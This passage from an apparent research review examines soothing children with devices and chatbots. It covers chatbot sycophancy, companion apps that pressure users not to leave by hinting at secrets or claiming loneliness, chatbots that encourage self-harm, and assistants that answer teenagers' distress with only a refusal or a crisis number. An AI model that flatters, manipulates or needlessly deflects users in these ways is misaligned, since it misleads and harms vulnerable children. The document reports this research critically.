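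Konok and colleagues tried to separate the two directions by using each year's measures to predict the next year's. They tested whether device calming predicted later anger among children who started equally angry, and whether anger predicted later device calming among families who started with the same habits. The evidence that anger predicted later device calming was weaker (p = 0.094, above the conventional 0.05 threshold), although the paper's abstract states both findings equally firmly.

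The weak p-value for the path from anger to device calming doesn't show that the path is absent. Its standardised size was 0.159, compared with 0.128 for the path from device calming to anger, though the two are not strictly comparable because one predicts a score and the other a choice between two categories. Children's anger may therefore lead parents to use devices about as much as devices make children angry. The result for effortful control is clearer, because device calming predicted weaker control but weaker control did not predict device calming.

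The influence may well run both ways. Stephanie Reich of the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues followed more than 200 families from when the child was 9 months old to age two and a half. According to LAist's *Using screentime to calm kids is tied to problem behavior later*, more use of devices to calm or distract was linked to more biting, hitting and kicking, and to more stress for mothers later. Stressed mothers in turn used devices more. Fathers did not show the same rise in stress, which Reich thinks may be because mothers do more of the daily work.

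Other findings are less consistent. Konok and colleagues describe an earlier study by Gordon-Hacker and Gueron-Sela in which mothers' use of devices to calm their children predicted more negative emotion later, but only in children who initially showed little of it. Radesky found problems mainly in children with intense temperaments. The two teams measured different traits in children of different ages, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they leave it unclear which children are most at risk. *Problematic Digital Technology Use Measures in Children Aged 0 to 6 Years* (Selak, Horvat and Žmavc, 2025) also reports a null result from Gueron-Sela's research on families after lockdown.

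Two recent surveys collected data only once, so they cannot show whether device use came before children's emotional difficulties. Tan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Parental Media Soothing Lead to the Risk of Callous–Unemotional Behaviors*, surveyed 1,095 Chinese parents of children aged 3 to 7. Children whose parents soothed them with media had slightly poorer emotion regulation (a correlation of −0.17, or about 3% of the variation), and the link was weaker in children with good effortful control. Kwon, Armstrong and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Associations of Screen Media Use Patterns with Executive Functioning*, studied 238 American mothers with children aged 3 and 4. Difficulty in managing emotions was linked to time on mobile devices but not to total screen time. Watching videos on a mobile device was also closely associated with mothers' use of screens to calm the child.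 This pattern would appear whether calming by phone did harm or mothers used the phone because the child was difficult.

A weakness of even the better studies, as of much of the research on parents' reactions, is that the same parent usually reports both the device use and the child's behaviour. Few studies so far have used stronger designs. Selak and colleagues found 95 studies of problematic device use in children up to 6, of which 73 measured everyone once, six followed children over time and six were experiments. They concluded that early exposure, use before sleep and solitary use were consistently linked to poor outcomes, and that calming with devices needed more research. A trial that randomly assigned some parents to a course in other ways of calming, and then tracked both their device use and their children's tempers, would give much better evidence about cause than another survey.

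### Why parents do it

For *Exploring the Beliefs of Latine Mothers and Fathers from Diverse Backgrounds*, Ochoa (2025) interviewed 20 mothers and 20 fathers of children under 5 in Southern California. They said devices both helped and complicated managing behaviour, and brought both relief and stress. In earlier research that Ochoa reviews, parents turned to a device when a toy had failed, on errands, before bed, or while doing chores that could be dangerous for a small child. Some of these parents feared that their children would come to depend on screens for comfort. Ochoa argues that researchers often blame poorer families for choices strongly influenced by low wages and a lack of safe or affordable places to go.

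Calming children with devices is also hard to avoid. Spill's *Parental reliance on digital devices to calm youngsters* reports that most parents in Reich's study rarely did this with babies, but all of them did it at least some days a week by the time their children were toddlers. If any use at all caused serious harm, nearly every toddler in the study would have been harmed. Radesky and Reschke both worry about parents using a device by default, but accept it on a long journey or during a work call.

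Radesky thinks parents increasingly use devices by default to calm children because the child gets a cartoon, the parent gets quiet, and both are more willing to do the same next time. Children lose practice at calming themselves, and parents lose practice at calming them and may stop believing they can do it without a device.

### What carries over to a chatbot

A chatbot soothes a child by talking. A 13-year-old might learn at eleven at night that her friends have gone to a film without her, and tell a chatbot. It might reply that being left out hurts, ask whether anything happened earlier in the week, and suggest speaking to one friend in the morning. A good parent might respond the same way. Radesky's complaint that a device "just distracts the child" does not apply to such an exchange, because the chatbot keeps her attention on what upset her, while a cartoon would take her mind off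 it.

Talking about a feeling does not guarantee working through it. Working through the insult would change how the girl sees it or what she does next, and she could retell it for an hour without either change. The Texas boy who kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK was also talking about his worry. Each reassuring answer might have eased it for a while, but if it came back, he had only practised asking again. This resembles the loop Radesky describes with tablets, and it can happen even when a child and a chatbot discuss only feelings. If ChatGPT had suggested that he list the topics he found hardest and start with one, he could have done the same on his own for the next test.

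The child also starts the exchange with a chatbot, whereas in the device studies the parent hands over the device. This is partly an advantage, because the child has to notice that they are upset and look for help, which a toddler given a tablet doesn't need to do. But a mother who hands over a phone knows that something is wrong and can talk about the burst balloon at bedtime. The 13-year-old's mother may be asleep and never hear about the film.

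Reverse causation is also a different problem when children choose to use the device themselves. Researchers studying tablets have to separate the effect of the device from the effects of a difficult toddler and a tired parent, while those studying chatbots have to account for distressed children being more likely to open one. The Jed Foundation's survey did not resolve this second problem.

Because a chatbot is available at any hour, it is harder to judge how much practice at calming down a child loses by using one. At eleven at night, there may be no parent available for it to replace. The girl might instead have texted a cousin, or lain awake and found in the morning that the film mattered less. Getting through the night alone is also practice, of a kind that teenagers increasingly need. A parent can wait a moment before helping, but a chatbot answers whenever she writes. Unless its makers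 have built in a delay or a question about what she has already tried, she can skip trying to calm herself. Parents can also take a tablet away at the checkout, but few are present to end a conversation at midnight.

The main limit on the comparison is age, because the device studies observed children between 9 months and about 7 years old. A 13-year-old can already do much of her own calming, so she may lose less from one soothing conversation. She also has different things to learn, such as how to tell a friend that she is hurt. The effect Konok found, a quarter of a standard deviation, therefore can't be used to estimate what a chatbot does to a teenager. It is more relevant to a talking toy that comforts a four-year-old, although the toy, unlike a cartoon, can ask why she is crying.

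The concern about devices becoming the default way to calm down probably does apply to chatbots. A child who talks to a chatbot once after a bad day is like the toddler given a phone on a long flight. A child who turns to one first every time may be missing practice at managing feelings, both alone and with other people. Few children seem to do this, since hardly any in the Common Sense Media survey would turn to a chatbot before anyone else.

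There is little direct evidence about using talking machines to soothe children. Reschke said in the July 2026 podcast that researchers "don't know very much about AI use with children" and need to study AI toys, because the toys might replace exchanges between parents and children. The device studies covered phones, tablets and television, so they cannot show whether a device that talks back calms a child faster, or teaches her more, than a cartoon does.

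An experiment could compare children of the same age who, after a mild disappointment, talk to a chatbot, talk to a parent, watch a video or wait alone. It would have to measure how each child copes with a second disappointment when no help is available. Measuring only how calm the children were five minutes after the first one would probably make the video look very effective.

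## Sympathy and agreement from a chatbot

A cartoon can calm an upset child, but a chatbot can tell her that her anger makes sense, at any hour and as often as she asks. Whether that helps her depends on what else the reply contains, which depends on how companies build chatbots.

### How a chatbot produces a sympathetic reply

Chatbots run on *language models*, programs that use patterns in large amounts of text to calculate which words are likely to come next. When a child types that her best friend was mean to her, the program adds a likely word or part of a word to its reply, then repeats this until the reply is complete. In books and online, people who describe being hurt often receive sympathy, so sympathetic words are likely. The program also has little information about what happened except the child's message, so its reply starts from her version of events.

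A chatbot trained only to predict text would give erratic advice, so companies train it further on human ratings. People read two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. The company uses these choices to train a second program to predict people's preferences, then adjusts the chatbot until its replies score highly. This can amplify a slight preference. If raters pick the more flattering reply 55 times in 100, the second program will score flattery a little higher, and a chatbot adjusted for the highest score may flatter users far more often than that. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) links this kind of training to *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Companies can produce this tendency without intending to, because raters see a reply that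 sounds kind but never learn what happened to the user afterwards.

Ordinary users have a similar preference. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, mostly saying that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to give objective advice as a reason.

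Companies also write instructions, which the user does not see, that set the chatbot's name, manner and limits. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their three chatbots identical instructions on tone and changed only how each should respond to the user's views, so instructions alone can change how much a chatbot agrees with the user. An AI companion's instructions may also describe a character with a past and a personality. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), assistants carry similar risks to companions because they share models and design features.

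Memory makes a chatbot's sympathy feel personal. The Australian regulator eSafety notes that companions remember details and can seem caring. When a child is asked how the chemistry test went, the chatbot appears to have been thinking about it all week, but the software has only stored a line of text and inserted it into a new conversation. People can also feel understood by a chatbot without memory. Over three weeks, participants in Ibrahim's study felt increasingly understood by chatbots that kept no record between conversations.

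### The lunch-table story, typed to a chatbot

Suppose the nine-year-old whose friend left her out at lunch had told a chatbot instead of her father. She writes that her best friend made space for someone else and hates her, and that she will never speak to the friend again. A typical reply, invented here, might read: "I'm so sorry, that must have really hurt! You deserve friends who make room for you. A real friend wouldn't treat you like that. I'm here whenever you want to talk."

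| What a good response includes | Her father | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Saw her walk past the biscuits | Has only what she types, once she decides to type |
| Naming | Added "lonely" to "cross" | Offers "hurt", a fair guess from her words |
| Accepting | Said he would have been hurt too | Does this at once, and warmly |
| Setting limits | Told her she could not push her brother | Has no information about the push |
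| Modelling | Lost his temper and calmed down | Has no temper to lose |
| Solving | Asked what she could do tomorrow | Could ask the same, but here offers only more talk |
| Following up | Asked how lunch went | Can do so if it has memory and she comes back |
| Repairing | Apologised for shouting | Has no quarrel with her to mend |

Better instructions could improve how a chatbot names a child's feelings and helps her solve problems. They could not let it see her shove her brother in the kitchen, or give it a bad mood that she could watch it recover from.

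The chatbot does have one advantage over many parents. It will not tell her that she is making a fuss about nothing or threaten to send her to bed, the kinds of reaction most clearly linked with children's difficulties. A patient father is also a high standard to compare it with, since a tired one might have told her that the friend was horrible, as the chatbot nearly did.

The father, however, can find out what happened in other ways. He knows the friend, has watched earlier quarrels, and learns on Saturday that his daughter had been passing on the friend's secrets. The chatbot gets this information only if she types it, and she has little reason to after reading that a real friend wouldn't treat her like that.

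### Accepting a feeling and endorsing the story

A chatbot can accept a child's feeling by saying "That must have really hurt," but if it adds "A real friend wouldn't treat you like that," it is judging another child after hearing only one side. Emotion coaching depends on accepting the feeling while leaving open whether the other child did wrong.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues use the term *social sycophancy* for affirming people's actions, views and self-image. A chatbot can do this even while contradicting the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it is both disagreeing with them and flattering them. A girl who had begun to wonder about those secrets could easily drop the thought after a reply like that.

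*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on requests for advice, accounts of quarrels and statements about harmful acts. The models affirmed what the person had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where writers ask whether they were in the wrong, and the forum had judged every one of these writers to be at fault. The models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases. The forum's rate of support was zero because the researchers chose only such posts, and its members had also heard only one side. Companies have since released newer versions of GPT-4o and other models in the study, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

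*TD-DPO* (2026) describes a method for reducing sycophancy in therapy for autistic children. The researchers gave four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, dialogue between a doctor and an autistic child and examined the reply each model wrote for the doctor. Sycophancy was common and often came with praise for wrong answers. The study did not test how children respond to the models.

Warmth and agreement often come together, but they have different effects. Cheng and colleagues asked 804 American adults to imagine a quarrel in which most people thought they were at fault, then to read a reply that either took their side or did not. Half the replies in each group were warm and human-sounding, and half were neutral and machine-like. People who read a reply on their side felt more in the right and less inclined to make amends. The warmth of the reply made no detectable difference. In a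 second experiment, with 801 people, believing that a person rather than an AI had written the reply also made no difference. A chatbot could therefore comfort the nine-year-old without condemning her friend, but if it took her side, it could make her less willing to make up even if its tone was neutral.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a way to tell sympathy from agreement. It scores a chatbot separately for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. When people rated chatbots built to be more or less sycophantic, the two kinds differed by more than two standard deviations in uncritical agreement but by less than half of one in excitement. Exclamation marks are therefore a poor guide for a parent glancing at a conversation. When a child complains about another child, it matters more whether the reply allows that the other child may have had a reason.

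Even careful replies can overstate a child's complaint. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) gives a model answer, deliberately low in emotion, to a teenager who has fought with her best friend and writes that the friend gets jealous when she talks to others. The answer sensibly suggests a calm talk without blame, and a trusted adult if she feels stuck. But it also suggests asking the friend to feel secure "without controlling who I talk to", although the teenager had described the friend as jealous, not controlling.

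### What constant agreement might do

The best evidence on how agreement affects people comes from adults. In the third experiment of a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 Americans each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and about 10% less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour. The preprint gives a likely reason, which is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often. Participants whose chatbot took their side also trusted it more and were more willing to return to it. The average age across the preprint's three experiments was 38.

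Three fears about children go beyond these findings.

Friends argue back and sulk, and children learn to make up by having to win them round. Confiding in a chatbot may give them less of this practice. In *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, Çeri and Yılmaz (2026) argue that AI offers only the appearance of give and take, and that its predictability may leave children less prepared for people. Their review concerns children up to age 5 but, as they acknowledge, draws partly on research with older children, so this is reasoning and not an observed effect. Cheng's study did observe a weaker wish to make amends, but it involved adults and measured their intentions, not whether they apologised.

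A chatbot is always available, so a child can dwell on a grievance by retelling it every night. The evidence from adults on sycophantic chatbots and grievances is mixed. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, compared with a neutral one, neither increased blame for the other person nor made people less willing to see that person's side. Cheng's participants became surer of themselves, which is not quite the same as thinking worse of someone else. None of these experiments measured what happens when a child retells one grievance for weeks.

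**A chatbot has no needs of its own.** Friends sometimes need a listener too, so they may come to seem like hard work by comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues tested something close to this with 1,364 people from a sample that matched the American population. Those who used a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with an agreeing chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with a neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent as much time with others as before, but felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them, and this small gap partly explained their lower satisfaction. In a separate one-off experiment, people who had just talked to an agreeing chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and felt that they had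 already talked the matter through enough.

These effects are small, about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. They could be larger in a child who is still learning what to expect from friends, or smaller because a child sees friends at school every day, whether or not the company is satisfying.

The closest tests use simulated young people. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports a simulation of a class over 50 days. Simulated pupils confided in friends 16.7 times per 100 days of attendance when they had no chatbot, 8.9 times when they had one that affirmed whatever they told it, and 16.9 times when they had one designed to direct them back to reality. Quarrels were slightly less frequent with the affirming chatbot, at 4.5 against 5.3. The language model and the designers' rules limit how simulated pupils can behave, so the results are best read as predictions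 to test in a real school. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote scenarios about adolescent mental health, and a language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. When the chatbot suggested telling a parent, the researchers continued the conversation twice, once with the teenager agreeing and once with the teenager declining. This can show whether a chatbot gives up after the first no, but not what a real teenager would do next.

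### Companions that discourage goodbyes

Some companions do express needs of their own, typically when the user wants to leave. De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then send a goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies pressured the user emotionally to stay. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, some said the chatbot was lonely, some hinted at a secret, and some described grabbing the user by the arm. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is marketed for wellbeing, produced no such replies, so a companion app can be built without this pressure.

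The pressure works, at least on adults. In a follow-up experiment with 1,161 Americans, average age 42, people who received an ordinary goodbye sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. People whose companion hinted that it had one more thing to tell them sent 3.6 messages and stayed for more than a minute and a half, out of curiosity. Other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to stay and object. Enjoyment did not explain the longer stays, and many people replied politely while repeating that they had to go.

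Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Companions Can Emotionally Manipulate Children* (2026) reports that De Freitas has since suggested that companions exploit people's urge to look after others. It warns that a child may feel responsible for a machine that seems lonely. The experiment gives little support for this, because guilt did not explain why people stayed. But the participants were adults who had used the companion for 15 minutes, and a child who has confided in one for months may feel differently. No children took part in either study. The closest evidence from children is that a small share of young Australian users had encountered a chatbot that claimed to be jealous.

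### What children believe about the listener

How much a chatbot's sympathy and agreement affect a child may depend on what she thinks the chatbot is. Research on voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which are older and much less fluent than today's chatbots, suggests that many children see them as something between a person and a thing. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues (2021) found that children aged 6 to 10 often thought a voice assistant could be a friend. According to the Digital Wellness Lab's *Pulse Report* (2024), younger children in such studies are more likely than older ones to think the device is human, or to want its company when they are lonely.

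In the study behind Live Science's *Many kids are unsure if Alexa and Siri have feelings*, just 1% of children classed smart speakers as human and about 80% classed them as AI. Yet almost a third thought the speakers could think for themselves to some extent, and another 40% thought that maybe they could. Around 68% of the 8-year-olds felt it would be wrong to throw away a broken Alexa, compared with 37% of the 11-year-olds. For *The minds of machines* (2023), researchers asked 127 American children aged 4 to 11 about Alexa and the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Flanagan, one of the researchers, explained in Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *Roomba your pet and Alexa your friend* that children credit Alexa with thoughts and emotions but not the Roomba, although the Roomba moves by itself. A machine's ability to converse therefore seems to influence children's judgment more than its ability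 to move.

A chatbot's sympathy seems to matter more than its appearance. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies of chatbots and under-18s, focusing on *anthropomorphism*, or attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. In ten of the studies, children did this with characters such as an emu, a tree and a lagoon. Giving a chatbot a robot's face may therefore do little to remind a child what it is.

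Children can know that a chatbot is a machine and still treat it as a companion. Jayathilake and Ma found this in eight of the studies they reviewed. A child might explain that people programmed the chatbot, then ask for its favourite colour. Some children checked whether it remembered what they had told it before, and felt let down when it did not. Others told it secrets, family conflicts or suicidal thoughts because it would not judge them. Several valued being heard more than getting advice. Jayathilake and Ma found intimate disclosures only among school-age children and adolescents, but this may be because few of the studies included children under 6. Most of the studies also lasted only one or a few sessions, so they covered first reactions rather than settled relationships.

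Strong feelings about a chatbot may be less common than these examples suggest. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025) surveyed 303 Belgian pupils with an average age of about 16, 70% of whom had used Snapchat's My AI. Users rated how often they felt various emotions after chatting with it, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). Positive emotions such as enthusiasm or happiness averaged about 2, and negative emotions averaged 1.6. Younger pupils reported more positive feelings than older ones. The survey dates from 2023, when My AI was a few months old.

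### A friend's voice or a machine's

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) is the most direct test of which manner of speaking young people prefer in a chatbot. In the study, 284 American parents and their children, aged 11 to 15, each read two conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose ideas for a school project had been ignored by their group.

One chatbot used a *relational style*, talking like a caring friend. It said it hated that this had happened, was always there to listen and was proud of the pupil for thinking of speaking up. The other used a *transparent style*, being kind but stating plainly that an AI has no feelings. It said that many students feel left out in such situations and that groups sometimes overlook good ideas without meaning to. Both encouraged the pupil to talk to the group. The transcripts were 175 and 179 words long, and families read them in random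 order.

The young people rated each chatbot from 1 to 5 straight after reading its conversation, then said which they preferred. Of the 253 who expressed a preference, 66.8% chose the relational chatbot, 13.8% chose the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Another 27 wanted to chat with neither. Among parents with a preference, 53.4% chose the relational style for their child and 28.8% chose the transparent one.

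| Rating by 11- to 15-year-olds | Relational | Transparent | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | Yes |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | Yes |
| Likable | 4.38 | 3.77 | Yes |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | Yes |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | No (p = 0.082) |

Kim and colleagues conclude that plain speaking reduces closeness without making the chatbot seem less helpful. The figures support the first claim better than the second. The gap in helpfulness was not significant, but at 0.41 points it was wider than the significant gap in trust. The two analyses adjusted for different characteristics of the children, which may explain this. It is safer to conclude that the study did not establish a difference in helpfulness than that the two styles were equally helpful.

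The children who preferred the relational style tended to have more difficulties. Their parents rated their family relationships about 5 points lower than those of children who preferred the transparent style, on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. The children also rated their own anxiety about 6 points higher and reported more stress. Parents' ratings of depressive symptoms did not differ clearly between the groups. These comparisons are limited because only about 35 children preferred the transparent chatbot, and they cannot show whether the difficulties came before the preference. A child who gets little comfort at home may be drawn to a chatbot that offers it, or something else may cause both the difficulties and the preference.

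The sample was also unusual. Parents joined through a website for paid research, and 58% of the children had used a companion app, compared with 8% in the Australian survey. Kim and colleagues also could not change the tone without changing some of the content. Only the transparent chatbot suggested that the group might have meant no harm, so some children may have chosen a chatbot because it took the pupil's side rather than because of its tone.

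The young people only read these conversations. Reading a stranger's chat about a group project takes fifteen minutes, and the reader has nothing personal at stake. A child who tells a chatbot her own secret does, and she may find a reminder that it has no feelings either reassuring or cold. Cheng's experiments suggest that such reminders would not stop a chatbot from taking her side.

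## Chatbots that coach children in emotional skills

The chatbot that told a nine-year-old she deserved better friends gave her sympathy and an opinion. Developers can instead build one that does much of what her father did, by asking what happened, helping her name the feeling and having her plan what to say the next day.

The case for such a chatbot starts with children who have no parent who coaches them this way. Mansoor, Hamide and Tran (2025), in *Conversational AI in Pediatric Mental Health*, estimate that roughly 13–20% of under-18s have a diagnosable mental health condition in any year. Waiting lists, cost, distance and a shortage of specialists keep many of them from treatment, and an estimated 40–60% of those who start drop out. Many other children don't need a clinic, only somebody patient to talk to about ordinary troubles. Coaching also suits software, because people can write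 down its steps and a program can follow them without getting tired or sarcastic.

### How a coaching chatbot works

Suppose an 11-year-old boy stumbles while reading aloud and some classmates laugh. That evening he tells a coaching chatbot that he isn't going to school tomorrow.

The chatbot first asks the boy what happened today. Once he has told the story, it helps him name the feeling, perhaps by offering "embarrassed", "angry" and "worried" while leaving him free to reject all three. He chooses "embarrassed". The chatbot then explores the cause by asking what the worst part was. He writes that his friend Sam laughed too, so the problem is now more about Sam than about reading. The next step is a strategy, such as telling Sam that the laughter hurt. Finally, the chatbot helps him practice. He types what he would say, the chatbot answers as Sam might ("I was only joking"), and he tries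 again. The chatbot then asks when he will see Sam.

A language model on its own might skip most of the coaching steps and offer more sympathy. Developers can prevent that by pairing the model with a *state machine*, a simple program that records which step the conversation has reached and decides when it may move on. *Lilo* (2026), a paper on a tool that children use to practise communicating online, describes a system built this way. The model writes the replies and the state machine keeps the steps in order, so a child gets no advice about another person before mentioning them.

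Earlier tools could take a child through steps in order but could not hold a conversation. *Lilo* summarises a review of commercial voice programs for teaching children social and emotional skills. The review nicknamed two common types "The Lecturer", which talked at the child, and "The Bulldozer", which ignored the child's answers and continued its script. *A Chatbot-Based Coaching Intervention for Adolescents to Promote Life Skills*, a 2020 pilot, used suggestions from 41 adolescents and combined a chatbot with cartoons about difficult situations. Language models made looser conversation possible. ChaCha, a South Korean prototype among the 2024 studies reviewed by Jayathilake and Ma, guided children aged 8 to 12 to talk about personal events and their feelings about them. According to *PACEE* (2025), whose own assistant coaches the parent, few systems of this sort serve younger children.

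Alongside, an American program that schools buy for their pupils, uses a chatbot to coach emotional skills in seven steps. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The chatbot expresses sympathy, explains how a skill could help, gives examples, has the pupil apply the skill to their own life, asks them to try it, checks how it went, and praises the effort whatever the result. When the researchers studied the program in the first half of 2024, it had more than 120 chat modules covering over 50 common problems, such as making friends or feeling anxious. Its developers used generative AI cautiously, to add sympathetic sentences such as "I understand it must be hard to feel so alone". They shaped the seven steps partly by analysing more than 5,000 chats, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet rigorously tested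 the sequence.

### Why the steps matter

A conversation with a companion chatbot has no set end. The user chooses the topics and the company gains if the user keeps talking, which is why some companion apps send pleading messages to people who try to leave. Each Alongside chat covers one problem from start to finish, which gives pupils a reason to stop, though they can come back.

The steps also limit what the chatbot can say. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% of whom reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Younger adolescents reported this more often than older ones. These are self-reports, and some teenagers may have counted a clumsy reply that a researcher would not. But a chatbot that draws mostly on prepared material has far fewer chances to encourage self-harm.

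Mansoor and colleagues point out that scripted systems are predictable but cope badly with the unexpected. While choosing a word for his feeling, the boy might mention that his father hit him for crying, and a Bulldozer would go on to the breathing exercise. Alongside therefore runs a separate program that screens everything pupils type for signs of self-harm, violence or abuse. If it detects a risk, the chatbot asks the pupil whether it has understood correctly. If the pupil says yes, the chatbot asks about severity and provides a crisis line and a safety plan, while the school's staff receive an email and a text message. If the pupil says no, a member of Alongside's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours.

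General-purpose assistants fall between the two designs. In *Conversational AI and young people's mental health* (2026), Schleider and Morris argue that these assistants often respond to distress with a refusal or a crisis number, which may protect the company but leaves the teenager with the problem. They are equally critical of open-ended talk that imitates therapy, which can encourage dependence and false beliefs about mental health. They want assistants to give some immediate help and then guide teenagers to support that researchers have tested. Schleider helped to evaluate one such form of support, Alongside.

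### Three meanings of "it helped"

The boy who was laughed at might feel better by bedtime. He might also learn, for example, that he was embarrassed about reading but hurt by Sam, and that the two feelings call for different responses. Or he might cope a month later, when somebody laughs at him again and he doesn't have his phone with him.

A child may feel better, know more about emotions, or handle his own emotions better when the chatbot is absent, and any one of these can happen without the others. He could cheer up without learning anything, or pass a quiz on emotions and still shove the next boy who laughs. Only the third result counts as learning to regulate emotion, and it is the hardest to measure because the chatbot isn't there when it happens. In studies that found a chatbot "works", researchers have usually measured whether children felt better.

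### Trials with teenagers

The largest body of evidence concerns distress. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (2025), by Feng, Tian and colleagues, covers 31 randomized trials with 29,637 participants, mostly aged between 15 and 39. People who used a chatbot ended up less distressed than people who had usual care, reading material or nothing, and the average user was doing better than about 64% of the comparison group. But the chatbots had little effect on *self-efficacy*, a person's confidence in being able to handle things. Confidence is not the same as ability, but users who had learned to manage without help would be expected to become somewhat more confident.

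These findings may not extend to a 13-year-old. Most of the participants were adults, and most of the reliable results came from an older kind of chatbot, while children mostly confide in generative ones. Feng and colleagues found consistent benefits from systems that select from prepared replies, but inconclusive results for generative ones. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, another meta-analysis, similarly found a modest benefit for depression from scripted chatbots and no robust evidence of benefit from those built on language models.

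The evidence on anxiety is also inconsistent. Feng's team found that chatbots reduced it about as much as they reduced other distress. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled eight trials of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. It found almost no difference in anxiety, but depression improved in a pooled analysis of ten trials. Neither paper establishes how chatbots affect worried children.

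Few trials have enrolled only minors. Yaacob, Doheir and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)*, reviewed 19 studies of digital mental health tools for young people. Only four enrolled under-18s alone, and nine mixed minors with adults without separating their results. They found one randomized trial of a chatbot for ages 13 to 18, a body image programme by Matheson and colleagues. The studies with the strongest designs tested online courses guided by a human therapist, without AI. Studies tended to be weaker for systems that worked more independently, but this reflects a gap in the research and doesn't prove that such systems fail.

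Cohen and colleagues evaluated Alongside with pupils aged 10 to 18 at five public schools in Texas and New Mexico. Pupils rated their own distress on a scale from 0 to 40 when they signed up, then again after one and three months. Distress had fallen slightly among the 43 pupils who answered at one month. At three months, 85 answered, and the fall was no longer statistically significant.

Pupils who were distressed at the start improved more, at both one month and three months. That is the hoped-for result of a program meant to catch problems early, but it would also happen if the chatbot did nothing, because people tend to sign up on bad days and feel more normal later. The study had no comparison group to show how much of the improvement came from this. The distressed subgroup was also small, with 20 pupils at one month and 42 at three. Of the 1,356 pupils who agreed to share their data,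 only a few completed the later questionnaires, and they may have been the ones who liked the app. Alongside also collected the data, and some of the paper's authors work there.

Smaller studies mostly show that teenagers will use such tools. In *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth*, 20 rural LGBTQ+ Americans aged 14 to 19 used REALbot, a chatbot designed for them, for a week. They liked it and sent a median of 30 messages each, but their isolation and low mood did not change significantly. A week is probably too short to expect a change. Research on language-model therapy is at an even earlier stage. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues built a GPT-4o chatbot to help depressed young people take up activities again. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (2026) describes how they used simulated patients and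 clinical experts to check whether it delivered the treatment properly. Testing this first is sensible, because a trial would be poor evidence about the treatment if the chatbot strayed from it.

### Younger children and reading aloud

Enthusiasm for using these chatbots in early childhood far exceeds the evidence for them. In *Digital companions in early childhood education*, Özdemir Beceren, Sarıtaş and Baydemir (2025) found 13 studies of chatbots and *social-emotional learning* in children up to age 8. Social-emotional learning means teaching skills such as recognising feelings, calming down and getting on with others. Nine of the studies set out to address these skills, and only two of the 13 had children as participants. Many of the rest described a design or a theory. The studies rarely considered long-term effects or what adults should do while children use the chatbots.

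The better experiments with this age group are about reading. In *dialogic reading*, the adult stops to ask the child about the story and builds on the answers. This gives them a natural chance to talk about feelings, and a chatbot can ask such questions too, but most trials so far have measured language skills.

| Study | Children | Compared with | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Yin and colleagues, in *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills* | 148 in Beijing, average age almost 6, from less-resourced families | A human reading partner | Understanding of the story |
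| *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* | 67 aged 5 to 8 | Reading led by a parent | Comprehension and vocabulary |
| Dong and colleagues, in a review described below | Kindergarteners with ADHD | Reading led by a parent | Spoken vocabulary and character reading |

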